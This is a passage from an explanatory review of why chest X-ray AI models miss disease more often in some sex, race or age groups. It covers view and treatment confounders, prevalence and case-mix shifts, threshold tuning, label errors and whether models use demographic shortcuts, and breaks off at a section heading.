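When Olesen and colleagues balanced the Stanford test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant. The test used 972 images with drain labels, so it could have missed a small remaining gap. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), they found that heart monitor wires might play a similar role, but they did not test whether balancing the wires would close the gap.

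Drains and wires are signs of treatment, not X-ray settings, but they open a gap the same way views do. The model's scores depend on something other than the disease, and it is more common in one sex than the other. When the model moves to a hospital that uses drains differently, the gap can reverse.

### View is also a sign of severity

Doctors choose the view according to how ill the patient is, so it is not a purely technical setting. Yayan compared AP and PA films in the NIH collection, adjusting for age and sex. The odds of a label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) were 3.3 times as high on AP films, compared with 1.7 times for pleural effusion and 1.2 times for cardiomegaly. Some of the difference may come from the patient's position or the magnified heart, but patients who need a bedside film are also more likely to have these conditions.

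The same ambiguity affects any correction based on view. Suppose Black patients reach hospital at a different stage of illness from white patients, and therefore get a different mix of X-ray views. A separate threshold for each view would narrow the gap even though the timing of care caused it. Lotter's result is compatible with either the view itself or the timing of care being the cause.

Yayan points out that separating the effect of the view from that of illness severity would ideally take AP and PA films of the same patients, which the NIH collection does not provide. If a model's scores for one patient changed with the view, the cause would be the image itself. The distinction matters when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere. A threshold that corrects for the geometry of a portable film should still work there, but one that really corrects for severity would fail if the hospital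 also takes portable films of mildly ill patients.

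## Can a different mix of disease open the gap?

Hospitals differ widely in the share of their patients who are sick, but a change in that share cannot open an underdiagnosis gap by itself. It can help open one if the sick patients at the new hospital have illnesses that are harder to see, if staff reset the decision threshold to suit the new patients, or if the model learned in training that one group is usually healthier.

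Prevalence differs widely between hospitals. "No Finding" is the label on 10.0% of the Stanford images, 39.8% of the Boston images and 53.8% of the NIH images. Prevalence also differs between groups at the same hospital. Glocker and colleagues counted labels by race in a Stanford sample and in a Boston sample about half the size of the one used for the 39.8% figure.

| Share of images with the label | White | Asian | Black |
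|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, "No Finding" | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Boston, pleural effusion | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| Stanford, "No Finding" | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Stanford, pleural effusion | 41% | 42% | 33% |

### What prevalence cannot change

For a fixed model and a fixed threshold *t*, the underdiagnosis rate of a group *g* is:

P(score above *t* | sick, *g*) = sick patients in *g* scoring above *t* / all sick patients in *g*

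The model's score for an X-ray doesn't depend on the hospital's other patients. If the number of ill women doubles and the new patients' X-rays look like those of the women who were already ill, the number of ill women the model misses also doubles. The underdiagnosis rate for women stays the same, and so does the gap between women and men.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that a change in prevalence alone doesn't change the gap in error rates for any model that compares a score with a threshold, even if prevalence changes by a different amount in each group. In their simulated data, that gap stayed near 3 points however far they moved the prevalences, while the gap in the share of people who got a "yes" grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. They built the data so that sick people looked the same before and after, so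 the simulation confirms the arithmetic but can't show that this condition holds in real hospitals.

Prevalence does change how many patients the model misses and how reliable an all-clear is. Suppose a model calls 20% of sick patients healthy. Among 1,000 patients, it would wrongly clear 180 with Stanford's share of "No Finding" and 120 with Boston's. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, also explains that prevalence determines the absolute number of missed cases, whatever a test's error rates. An audit that counted missed patients would therefore find a large difference between the hospitals, although the underdiagnosis rate is 20% at both.

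### Which illnesses the sick patients have

The argument fails if sick patients at the new hospital look different, for example because more of them have mild disease.

Suppose a model misses 5% of severe cases and 35% of mild ones. If half of a group's sick patients have severe disease, its underdiagnosis rate is 20%. If only a quarter do, the rate is 27.5%. When the model moves to a hospital where the severe share falls from half to a quarter among sick women but stays at half among sick men, a gap of 7.5 points opens between the sexes. This can happen even if the number of sick women and the model's output for any given X-ray stay the same.

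Much smaller changes would produce the gap that Yang and colleagues found when they tested a Stanford model in Boston. With these invented miss rates, a fall of 13 points in the share of severe cases would produce the rise of 3.9 points in women, and a fall of about 3 points would produce the rise of 0.8 points in men. Nobody can check this against the public collections' labels, which record whether a finding is present but not how severe it is.

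Doctors have known about this effect in other tests for decades. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein reported in 1978 that a test's error rates can vary with the severity and location of the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant link between prevalence and a test's error rates. In the pooled analysis, specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears) fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each extra percentage point of prevalence.

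That link is consistent with the derivation because prevalence and the mix of cases often change together. At a hospital that X-rays people with slight symptoms, a smaller share of patients will be sick, and more of the sick patients will have mild disease. The extra errors then come from the change in the mix, and the lower prevalence is only a sign of that change.

In the Boston data, the mix of disease differs between Black and white patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their model missed were less likely than other sick patients to have a pleural effusion. By Glocker and colleagues' counts for their Boston test set, effusions are also less common in sick Black patients, appearing in 26% of their images compared with 38% of those of sick white patients.

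These counts limit how much of the gap effusions can explain. The model labelled 19% of sick white patients and 25% of sick Black patients as healthy. Effusions would explain the most if the model never missed a patient who had one. It would then have to miss about 31% of the other sick patients to reach 19% in white patients. The same miss rates, 0% with an effusion and 31% without, would give 22.5% in Black patients. The difference in effusions can therefore account for at most about 3.5 of the 6 points, although the groups may differ in other findings too.

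### Rebalancing the test patients

Glocker and colleagues directly tested whether differences between patients produce the gap. They ran the same model on the original test sets and on the versions balanced for race, age and disease prevalence. The table shows the share of sick patients the model classified as healthy.

| Group | Boston, original | Boston, rebalanced | Stanford, original | Stanford, rebalanced |
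|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Asian | 17% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Black | 25% | 21% | 23% | 20% |

The gap between Black and white patients shrank from 6 points to 1 in Boston and vanished at Stanford. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from statistical differences between the groups in the test set, not from a bias in the model.

Equal prevalence cannot have closed the gap, since the error rate among sick patients does not depend on prevalence. The threshold also doesn't seem to have moved much. The team aimed for a 20% rate over all sick patients, and the overall Boston rate is still about 20% when the three groups are given equal weight. The rebalancing must have changed which sick patients represented each group.

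Age is the most likely explanation. Black patients in the Boston sample were on average 61 years old, compared with 66 for white patients, and models tend to label sick patients as healthy more often when they are younger. If the team also evened out the share of effusions, that would have narrowed the gap, but by the calculation above it could not have closed it completely.

Even if age explains the gap, the model still wrongly cleared a quarter of the sick Black patients in the hospital's actual population. The rebalanced result suggests that white patients of the same age with the same illnesses would fare almost as badly. In that case, the fault would lie in how the model scores younger people, and a developer should fix that.

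Two gaps remained after the rebalancing. It evened out the race groups but not the sexes, and in Boston the model still classified 21% of sick women and 19% of sick men as healthy, the same as before. For effusions, the model found 80% of cases in Black patients and 85% in white patients after rebalancing, almost the same difference as before. At Stanford, the figures were 72% and 78%.

Smaller effusions in Black patients could explain why the model finds fewer of them, but not why it also raised fewer false alarms in Black patients who had no effusion (16% against 22% in the rebalanced Boston set). A difference in severity affects only the scores of people who have the disease.

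Yang and colleagues ran a similar test in which every combination of age and race, such as white patients aged 20 to 40, had the same number of images and the same prevalence. The gap shrank in some cases, including the race gap for "No Finding" and the age gap for cardiomegaly. Significant gaps remained, and the team concluded that differences in prevalence are only one of several causes. The test cannot isolate the effect of prevalence, because it also changed the ages of the patients in each race group and could not balance the severity of disease.

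### A threshold tuned again

The derivation assumes a fixed threshold. If a hospital sets a new one by maximising F1, the threshold is generally lower where "No Finding" is more common.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where that threshold lies. Applied to "No Finding", their theorem means that a model maximises F1 if it clears a patient with score *s* exactly when

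*b* × P(*s* | healthy) / ((1 − *b*) × P(*s* | sick)) ≥ *J*

Here *b* is the share of images labeled "No Finding". *J* is the number of correct all-clears divided by the sum of correct all-clears, wrong all-clears and healthy patients whom the model flags. The left side is the odds that a patient with this score is healthy, so it rises with *b*. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the best F1 the model can reach.

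A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes a model with an AUROC of 0.85 whose scores follow bell curves of equal width among sick and healthy patients, calibrated for a hospital with Stanford's share of "No Finding". The threshold is tuned for F1 at that hospital, and again at one with Boston's share where patients are otherwise the same.

| Share labeled "No Finding" | Best F1 | Threshold on the model's original scale | Sick patients called healthy | Healthy patients cleared |
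|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 8% | 52% |
| 39.8% | 0.73 | 0.09 | 26% | 80% |

The underdiagnosis rate triples although neither the model nor the appearance of any disease has changed, and the gap between groups grows too. If women's scores are a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men's at both hospitals, the gap is about 1.6 percentage points at the first threshold and about 3.4 at the second. An auditor at the first hospital could easily have missed the smaller gap.

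Lipton and colleagues proved that if a model cannot distinguish the two classes at all, answering "yes" for every patient gives the best F1. For the "No Finding" label, that means calling every patient healthy, so triage would miss everyone who is sick.

Hospitals have a reason to retune a model's threshold when disease prevalence changes. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained models for 30 medical image tasks and tested them on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Thresholds tuned on balanced development data no longer gave the best results once prevalence changed, and calibration generally got worse. Keeping the old threshold preserves the error rates in each group but may suit the new hospital badly, while a new threshold may score better overall but miss more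 sick patients.

Readers often cannot tell from published results which choice the researchers made. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets. About three quarters reported no rule for turning scores into decisions, and only one mentioned recalibration.

### Base rates learned in training

Prevalence can also shape the model itself, which may learn to lean towards "healthy" for a group that is usually healthier in the training data. Bayes' rule gives the size of this tilt:

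odds of "No Finding" = odds in the patient's group × strength of the evidence in the image

In the Boston training set that Glocker and colleagues used, 29% of white patients' images and 40% of Black patients' images carried the label. The odds are 0.41 and 0.67, a ratio of about 1.6, so an X-ray that scores 0.50 for a white patient would score 0.62 for a Black patient with the same signs. Both scores are well calibrated for the hospital's patients as a whole, but a sick Black patient is more likely than a sick white patient to score above a shared threshold.

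Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that ordinary training does this by default, because it calibrates each group to its own prevalence in the training data. Their evidence is from chest drains, not sex or race. They built training sets in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and most of the patients without a collapsed lung did not. The resulting model had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together, but 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images where they did not.

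When Kina and Petersen recalibrated the scores of patients with and without drains to the same prevalence, the AUROC was 0.73 on both kinds of image. The model had therefore learned signs of the disease itself, but the base rates it had also learned outweighed them in the original scores. Drains are easy to see, though, and the researchers made their link to the disease very strong, so the effect for race or sex should be much weaker.

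A model that leans towards calling women healthy already misses more sick women at the source hospital, because the underdiagnosis rate depends only on the model, the threshold and the sick patients. When the model moves to a hospital where women are sick as often as men, the lean no longer matches a real difference in disease rates, and the scores become miscalibrated for at least one sex.

Glocker and colleagues' comparison of Boston-trained and Stanford-trained models allows a test of this for race, because they ran each model on both hospitals' images. The odds of the label were 1.6 times as high for Black patients as for white patients in the Boston training data, but only 1.2 times as high in the Stanford data. If the models had fully learned these base rates, the Boston model should be more inclined than the Stanford model to call Black patients healthy, whichever hospital the images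 come from. The table compares the measured rates with those expected if the models had fully learned the base rates, assuming bell-curve scores, the measured AUROC and the measured rate for white patients (19% in Boston and 20% at Stanford).

| Test images | Model trained in | Sick Black patients called healthy: expected with a full tilt | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 29% | 25% |
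| Boston | Stanford | 24% | 25% |
| Stanford | Boston | 31% | 23% |
| Stanford | Stanford | 24% | 23% |

The measured rate varies with the test images rather than the training hospital. The clearest mismatch is the Boston model at Stanford, which missed far fewer Black patients than its training data would predict. The expected figures are approximate, and the other rows could still contain a smaller effect of the training data, but learned base rates for race probably explain little of the gap in these ordinary models.

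The result changed when Glocker and colleagues trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUROC for disease was about the same as the ordinary model's. In Boston, however, it called 27% of sick Black patients and 18% of sick white patients healthy. That gap of 9 points, up from 6 with the ordinary model, is close to what a full tilt would produce. At Stanford, it called 23% of sick women and 18% of sick men healthy, while the ordinary model had called 20% of each healthy.

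A network that represents sex or race strongly can have larger gaps while ranking patients just as well. It is harder to establish whether an ordinary disease model represents them strongly enough for this to happen. Glocker and colleagues froze the Stanford disease model and trained a new final layer on its features to predict race, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. But features from a network trained only on everyday photographs did almost as well (0.77 to 0.79), and those from a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. Predicting race from a model's features therefore does not show that the model uses race to predict disease.

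The team then plotted patients in the feature space. In the ordinary model, patients showed no obvious separation by race or sex along the directions that distinguished sick from healthy patients. In the network trained on all three tasks, race and sex were clearly separated, but mostly along other directions. Statistical tests found some differences, for example in the effusion scores of Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the ordinary models used race, but warned that such plots could miss a weak link.

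In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the base rates by removing half of the Stanford images of women with edema and, in a second experiment, half of those of women with cardiomegaly. Ordinary models trained on the remaining images had gaps in error rates between the sexes of 0.10 for edema and 0.09 for cardiomegaly. When the team forced the features to look alike for women and men with the same diagnosis, the gaps fell to 0.02 and 0.01.

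The test images had the same cases removed, but by the derivation that should not affect the error rates, since the remaining sick women look like those removed. The model's use of sex is therefore a plausible source of most of the gap. But halving the number of sick women is a drastic change. In the Stanford data, the odds of an effusion are about 1.4 times as high for white patients as for Black patients, and a difference of that size would produce a smaller tilt.

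## Could faulty labels or confounding create an apparent gap?

Wrong labels can make a model that makes no mistakes appear to have an underdiagnosis gap, and they can also hide a real gap. The public chest X-ray collections contain many label errors. Researchers have found that these errors vary with patients' age, but nobody has shown that they vary enough with sex or race to explain the gaps in the Boston data. Confounding probably explains more of the race gap than label errors do. It occurs when groups differ in something else that affects the model's error rate, such as age.

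### From an X-ray to a label

The software that labels the Boston and Stanford images searches each radiologist's report for the diseases on its list and records each one as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. In their 2021 study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted everything except "positive" as negative. An image got the "No Finding" label if no disease was marked positive.

If a radiologist wrote only that pneumonia was possible, this rule counts the patient as healthy, but the CheXpert software's own definition does not. A model that predicts that this patient is healthy is therefore correct under this rule but has missed a disease under CheXpert's definition.

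A label can be wrong because the radiologist overlooked a disease or thought it too minor to mention, or because the software misread the report. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a Boston report in which the radiologist found no sign of pneumonia, but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia. Most such software also labels the whole examination rather than each image, so a side view can be labelled with a disease visible only from the front.

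### How a wrong label changes the measured rate

Suppose a group has 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are sick. The table shows what an audit would measure in three cases.

| Labels | Model | Measured underdiagnosis rate | Measured overdiagnosis rate | True underdiagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software gives 60 healthy patients a disease label | Always right | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Doctors miss 100 sick patients | Always right | 0% | 14% | 0% |
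| Doctors miss 100 sick patients | Misses the same 100 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

In the first case, 460 patients have a disease label, and the model correctly classifies 60 of them as healthy. The audit counts those 60 as missed disease. If another group's labels were all correct, the audit would show a 13-percentage-point gap even for a perfect model. In the second case, the model finds disease that the doctors missed, which the audit counts as false alarms. In the third, the model matches every label and gets a perfect score, although it misses a quarter of the sick patients.

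The third situation can arise because training rewards agreement with the labels. If doctors regularly leave a certain faint shadow out of women's reports, a model that can recognise a woman's X-ray can learn to label women's X-rays with that shadow "No Finding".

Doctors may also miss disease in no visible pattern. The model can't learn to reproduce each miss, so it gives everyone in the group a somewhat higher "No Finding" score. Some patients whose disease the doctors did report then cross the threshold for "No Finding", and the measured underdiagnosis rate rises.

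### The 2022 exchange

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so their test images had the same kinds of labelling error as their training images. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that this design could not show that the model underdiagnosed patients. Their letter, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, appeared in *Nature Medicine*, which had published the original study.

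Some researchers have argued that if doctors underdiagnose some groups, the test labels are wrong for those groups. A model that copies the doctors' bias may then show no gap, while a fair model will show one because it disagrees with the wrong labels. Researchers can interpret the measured gap as underdiagnosis only if they assume that the test labels are mostly correct. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be mostly correct too, and the model could not have learned its bias from them.

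Bernhardt and colleagues also distinguished label errors from differences in the groups' age, size or disease rates. For example, depending on race, "No Finding" applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40 in the Stanford data and 14% to 21% of those under 40. Such differences don't change the relationship between image and disease, and developers can correct for them by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds. When doctors label the same shadow as disease in one group and as "No Finding" in another, Bernhardt and colleagues considered relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

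In a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that researchers must account for confounders before they attribute a gap to the algorithm. Age is an obvious candidate, since Black patients in the Boston data tend to be younger than white patients.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply. According to *Diagnosis*, a news article by Lee (2022) in the magazine *The Pathologist*, they agreed with several points, including those about prevalence, biased training data and the use of software to assign "No Finding". They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such models on patients. They had already conceded part of the criticism, calling labels taken from reports "silver" at best in their 2020 study and acknowledging in the 2021 paper that nobody had tested the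 labelling software separately in each patient group.

The critics were right that the study could not identify a cause, but their argument about disease that doctors missed does not explain the results. The underdiagnosis rate counts only patients with a disease label. If that label is correct, a radiologist reported the disease and the model missed it. Patients whose disease the doctors missed are not counted in this rate, and when a fair model detects their disease, its overdiagnosis rate rises. The 2021 study instead found high underdiagnosis and low overdiagnosis in the same groups. Only false disease labels, as in the first case in the table, could make a fair model appear to underdiagnose a group.

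The argument about confounders has held up well for race, because most of the gap between Black and white patients disappeared when Glocker and colleagues rebalanced their Boston test set. The cause of a gap determines which remedy would work, although Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that it may make no difference to a patient who goes undiagnosed.

### How many false disease labels would it take?

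The gap that false disease labels create is roughly:

gap = difference in the share of disease labels that are false × (share of healthy patients cleared − share of sick patients cleared)

The model that Glocker and colleagues tested in Boston cleared 75% to 80% of healthy patients and about 20% of sick ones, a difference of roughly 60 points. For false labels to produce the 6-point race gap, the share of disease labels that are false would therefore have to be about 10 points higher in Black patients than in white patients.

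Such a difference should also affect the AUROC, because a model can rank a healthy patient with a false disease label below other healthy patients only by chance. Ten extra percentage points of false disease labels would lower the measured AUROC by about 0.04. The AUROC was 0.85 for both groups, with an uncertainty of only about 0.01 for Black patients. False disease labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of the race gap, unless the model is better at ranking Black patients and the two effects cancel out. They also can't explain why the model cleared more of the healthy Black patients.

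The sex gap in the same test is harder to judge because it was 2 points. A difference of only about 3 points in false labels between the sexes could produce it and would change the AUROC by about 0.01.

### How often the labels are wrong, and for whom

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 study, asked a radiologist to check 1,200 Boston reports that the software had labelled "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The radiologist saw only the text and agreed with the label for 64.1% of the reports. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, though with about 600 reports per sex, the check could have missed a difference of four or five percentage points. Accuracy did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80.

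This check covered only "No Finding" labels, so it shows how often the software labels sick patients as healthy, which affects what a model learns. It did not measure false disease labels, which could make a fair model appear to underdiagnose. The age pattern also runs in the wrong direction to explain the 2021 results, in which the youngest patients had the highest underdiagnosis rate.

*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) tested four labelling tools on all the labels. It compared their output with three radiologists' annotations of 692 Boston reports, balanced by age, sex and race, and 3,665 reports from Indiana University. The CheXpert software was right for 90.2% of the Boston labels and 92.6% of the Indiana ones. Each report has 14 labels, so the Boston figure means about 1.4 wrong labels per report. Error rates differed between age groups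 for nearly every tool and dataset. Three of the tools, including CheXpert, made the most errors on reports for patients over 80, while GPT-4 made the most on reports for those aged 60 to 80.

Reading the images themselves reveals more label errors. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists each judged 120 images from Boston and 120 from Stanford, 20 from each site for each of six labels. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the label.

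| Label | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

When a radiologist disagreed with the label, the original report usually supported the radiologist (in 61 of 71 cases in Boston and 64 of 70 at Stanford), so much of the error came from the labeling software. The radiologists often changed a disease label to "No Finding", which shows that some disease labels were false.

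The true frequency of label errors is uncertain because the team chose equal numbers of each label, which gives rare and unreliable labels more weight than they have in the full collections. The two radiologists also disagreed on about a fifth of the images, so some are ambiguous. The study did not compare label errors between sexes or races.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid report labels. They linked the Boston X-rays to hospital records and used three outcomes expected with a healthy chest: surviving the hospital stay, staying less than 10 days, and leaving within 7 days of the X-ray. They checked whether patients with the same "No Finding" score had the same outcomes across groups. Patients recorded as "Other" ethnicity died more often, and stayed longer, than other patients with the same score. Length of stay also differed by age, but the team could not tell whether labels or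 ordinary differences in care were the cause. These outcomes avoid the software's errors but introduce others, since people stay in hospital for many reasons unrelated to their lungs.

### Experiments with biased labels

In the systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, label and annotation problems made up 19% of the coded bias instances, half the share attributed to unrepresentative data. These figures count the problems researchers reported, not how much of any gap faulty labels cause. Researchers can measure that effect in experiments, where they know which labels they have changed.

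Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They changed the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of the patients who had the second-densest type of tissue and were imaged on one manufacturer's machines. This simulates doctors missing a disease in one group. The team set a single threshold to give a false alarm rate of 10% overall and tested the models against the original labels. The table shows the share of dense cases in the affected group that the model found.

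| Manufacturer with wrong labels | Share of all images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and in setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92% | 75% | 73% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 92% | 90% | 52% |

When the wrong labels affected a small group, the model missed far more cases in that group and hardly any more in the others. Setting the threshold on correct labels helped little, because the majority largely determines a shared threshold. False alarms fell in the affected group, from 17% to 9% for GE. The 2021 findings also showed more missed cases and fewer false alarms, so biased reports remain a plausible cause of those gaps.

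The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the model can recognise the group they fall on. When Stanley and colleagues put the same errors into a randomly chosen third of the images, the model performed about equally well on everyone. A network can identify the manufacturer perfectly, but ordinary disease models carry weaker information about race, so the same rate of wrong labels in one racial group would probably do less harm. The result also depends on the original labels being correct.

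Label errors can also exaggerate a real gap. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans. Each scan had one outline by expert radiologists and another by software. They measured accuracy by the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap.

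A model scored 0.730 in patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 in the oldest group when judged against the experts' outlines, a gap of 0.040. The gap was 0.056, 40% larger, when the same model was judged against the software's outlines. Training on the software's outlines widened the gap against the experts' outlines to 0.066. Each gap is uncertain by about 0.03 with 349 patients per group, so the exact percentage means little. But the gap against the experts' outlines remained when the team balanced the training data for difficult cases. They concluded that tumours in younger patients are intrinsically harder for the model to learn.

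Auditors rarely have expert labels to check the training labels against. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) propose finding places where a model's confident predictions differ from its training labels, then comparing the number and direction of these suspected errors between groups. The method can flag a group for closer checking, but correcting the bias requires knowing which group has the cleaner labels. If the model has fully learned the label errors, its predictions will match them, so the method will miss them.

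### When the second hospital labels differently

When a model moves to another hospital, the labels change as well as the patients. For example, a patient whose only abnormality is a broken rib counts as sick in Boston, where fracture is one of the labels, but gets "No Finding" at the NIH, where it is not. If an NIH-trained model predicts "No Finding" for such patients, an audit in Boston will count them as missed disease. If more of these patients are men, the audit will show a sex gap unrelated to how well the model reads X-rays.

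The same software can label reports less accurately at one hospital than at another because radiologists write differently. For the CheXpert software's "No Finding" label, Zhang and colleagues cite F1 scores of 76.9% on Stanford reports and 54.3% on Boston reports, though some of that difference may come from which reports the radiologists checked.

A small difference in labelling could produce a gap like the 3.2-point one that appeared when Yang and colleagues tested a Stanford model in Boston. Suppose a model misses 15% of sick patients and clears 75% of healthy ones, in both sexes and at both hospitals. At the source hospital, 5% of the patients labelled as sick are healthy, so the measured underdiagnosis rate is 18% for both women and men. At the target hospital, that share is 10% for women and still 5% for men. The measured rate for women rises to 21%, which creates a 3-point gap even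 though the model performs the same as before.

Radiologists would have to check about 430 images with disease labels for each sex to reliably detect that difference in labelling. The image audit described above covered 120 images per hospital and did not separate women from men.

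## Do models use a patient's sex or race as a shortcut?

A model can recognise a patient's sex, race and approximate age from a chest X-ray, but it doesn't necessarily use them to diagnose disease. If it uses them in place of signs of disease, it is using a demographic shortcut. The evidence that such shortcuts affect error rates is strongest for age, mixed for race and limited for sex.

### Reading race from an image

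In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Black, white or Asian. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from another hospital. Networks trained to distinguish Black from white patients reached 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images.

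The team then tried to predict race from things that might explain the result.

| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

None of them predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The team also could not find the signal in any one part of the X-ray. A ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Networks also predicted race well from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

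In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues had reached only 0.66 for predicting race, but they had 1,296 X-rays and retrained only the final layers of an existing network.

Gichoya and colleagues assumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients of all races the same way. Lotter later traced part of the racial signal to how the images were taken, so the networks may have identified some patients' race from the X-ray settings.

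The study did not test whether disease models make more errors because they can recognise race. It states that it established no new disparities, but also that models "appear to make use of this capability". That inference combines the study's own result with error gaps that others had already reported.

### Measuring what a disease model encodes

Gichoya and colleagues' networks learned race because the team trained them to. To find out whether a disease model picks up race along the way, researchers usually take three steps:

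1. They train a network to predict disease.
2. They freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change, and record the features it produces for each image.
3. They train a small classifier to predict race from those features alone, and test it on new patients.

If the small classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, it found no usable information about race. A higher value means that the network encodes race. The method also works for sex and for age, though for age researchers can report the average error in years.

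Foundation models encode sex especially strongly. When Askari and Golnari predicted patient attributes from RAD-DINO's features on Stanford images, the AUROC was 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age group and 0.78 for race. For BiomedCLIP, the figures were 0.89, 0.78 and 0.68.

In their 2025 audit of CheXzero, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify patients' demographics from the model's encoding of their X-rays, then compared it with three radiologists on 480 Boston X-rays. They found that the model encoded more demographic information than the radiologists could detect. The comparison favours the model, because the classifier was trained for this task and the radiologists had no practice at it.

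### Why encoding is not the same as use

Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers. Their sum measures disease, and their difference shows the patient's sex. The network's final layer adds the numbers to predict disease. A researcher who freezes the network and trains a new classifier on the two numbers can predict sex perfectly by subtracting one from the other. The network therefore encodes sex but does not use it to predict disease.

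Glocker and colleagues make the same argument with coloured shapes, and it fits their finding that a network trained only on everyday photographs encodes race about as well as a disease model. They also found that a disease model trained only on white patients encoded race as strongly as one trained on all patients. When they predicted race from an ordinary disease model, the AUROC was about 0.17 lower than from a network they had trained to predict both race and disease. In a separate audit, they found that the features of a chest X-ray foundation model differed more between sexes and races than those of a conventional model.

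Encoding does make a shortcut possible. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* splits a prediction into a separate rule for each group:

P(disease | image) = sum over groups of P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

If the image reveals the patient's group, the last term is close to 1 for that group and 0 for the others. The model can then apply a rule specific to the group, which can include how often its members were sick in the training data. If the image contains little information about the group, the model has to blend the groups' rules. In the primer, a network identified patients' groups with an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.986 across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute.

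A model may use sex as a shortcut because sex can be easier to detect than the disease. In *Beyond Invariance* (2022), a simple classifier trained on features of frontal Stanford X-rays predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.973 and pleural effusion with an AUROC of 0.861. The paper attributes the difference to breasts, which are often visible.

### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

Yang and colleagues (2024) compared many models trained on the same Boston images with different settings. They measured how strongly each model encoded an attribute such as sex or race and how large its underdiagnosis gap was.

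| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| "No Finding" | Age | 0.82 |
| "No Finding" | Sex and race together | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Models that encoded more about the patient tended to have larger gaps. This was also true when the team trained models to predict 14 labels at once. Judging by the p-values, each correlation in the table comes from only about 24 to 33 models. If those models were independent, the true correlation for sex and pneumothorax could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.80.

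A strong correlation across models does not show that encoding age causes the error gap, because something else could cause both. The models differed in training settings such as the learning rate, and a setting that lets a network fit the training data more closely could both strengthen its encoding of age and widen its error gaps.

Signs of disease can also correlate with demographics. In Boston, effusions are less common in Black patients, so a model that learns to detect effusions also learns something about race. If the groups also differ in other illnesses, those differences could cause an error gap even if the model never uses race.

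Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it. Their skin-image models also encoded age and sex, but the gaps were smaller than 2 percentage points.

### Changing the encoding on purpose

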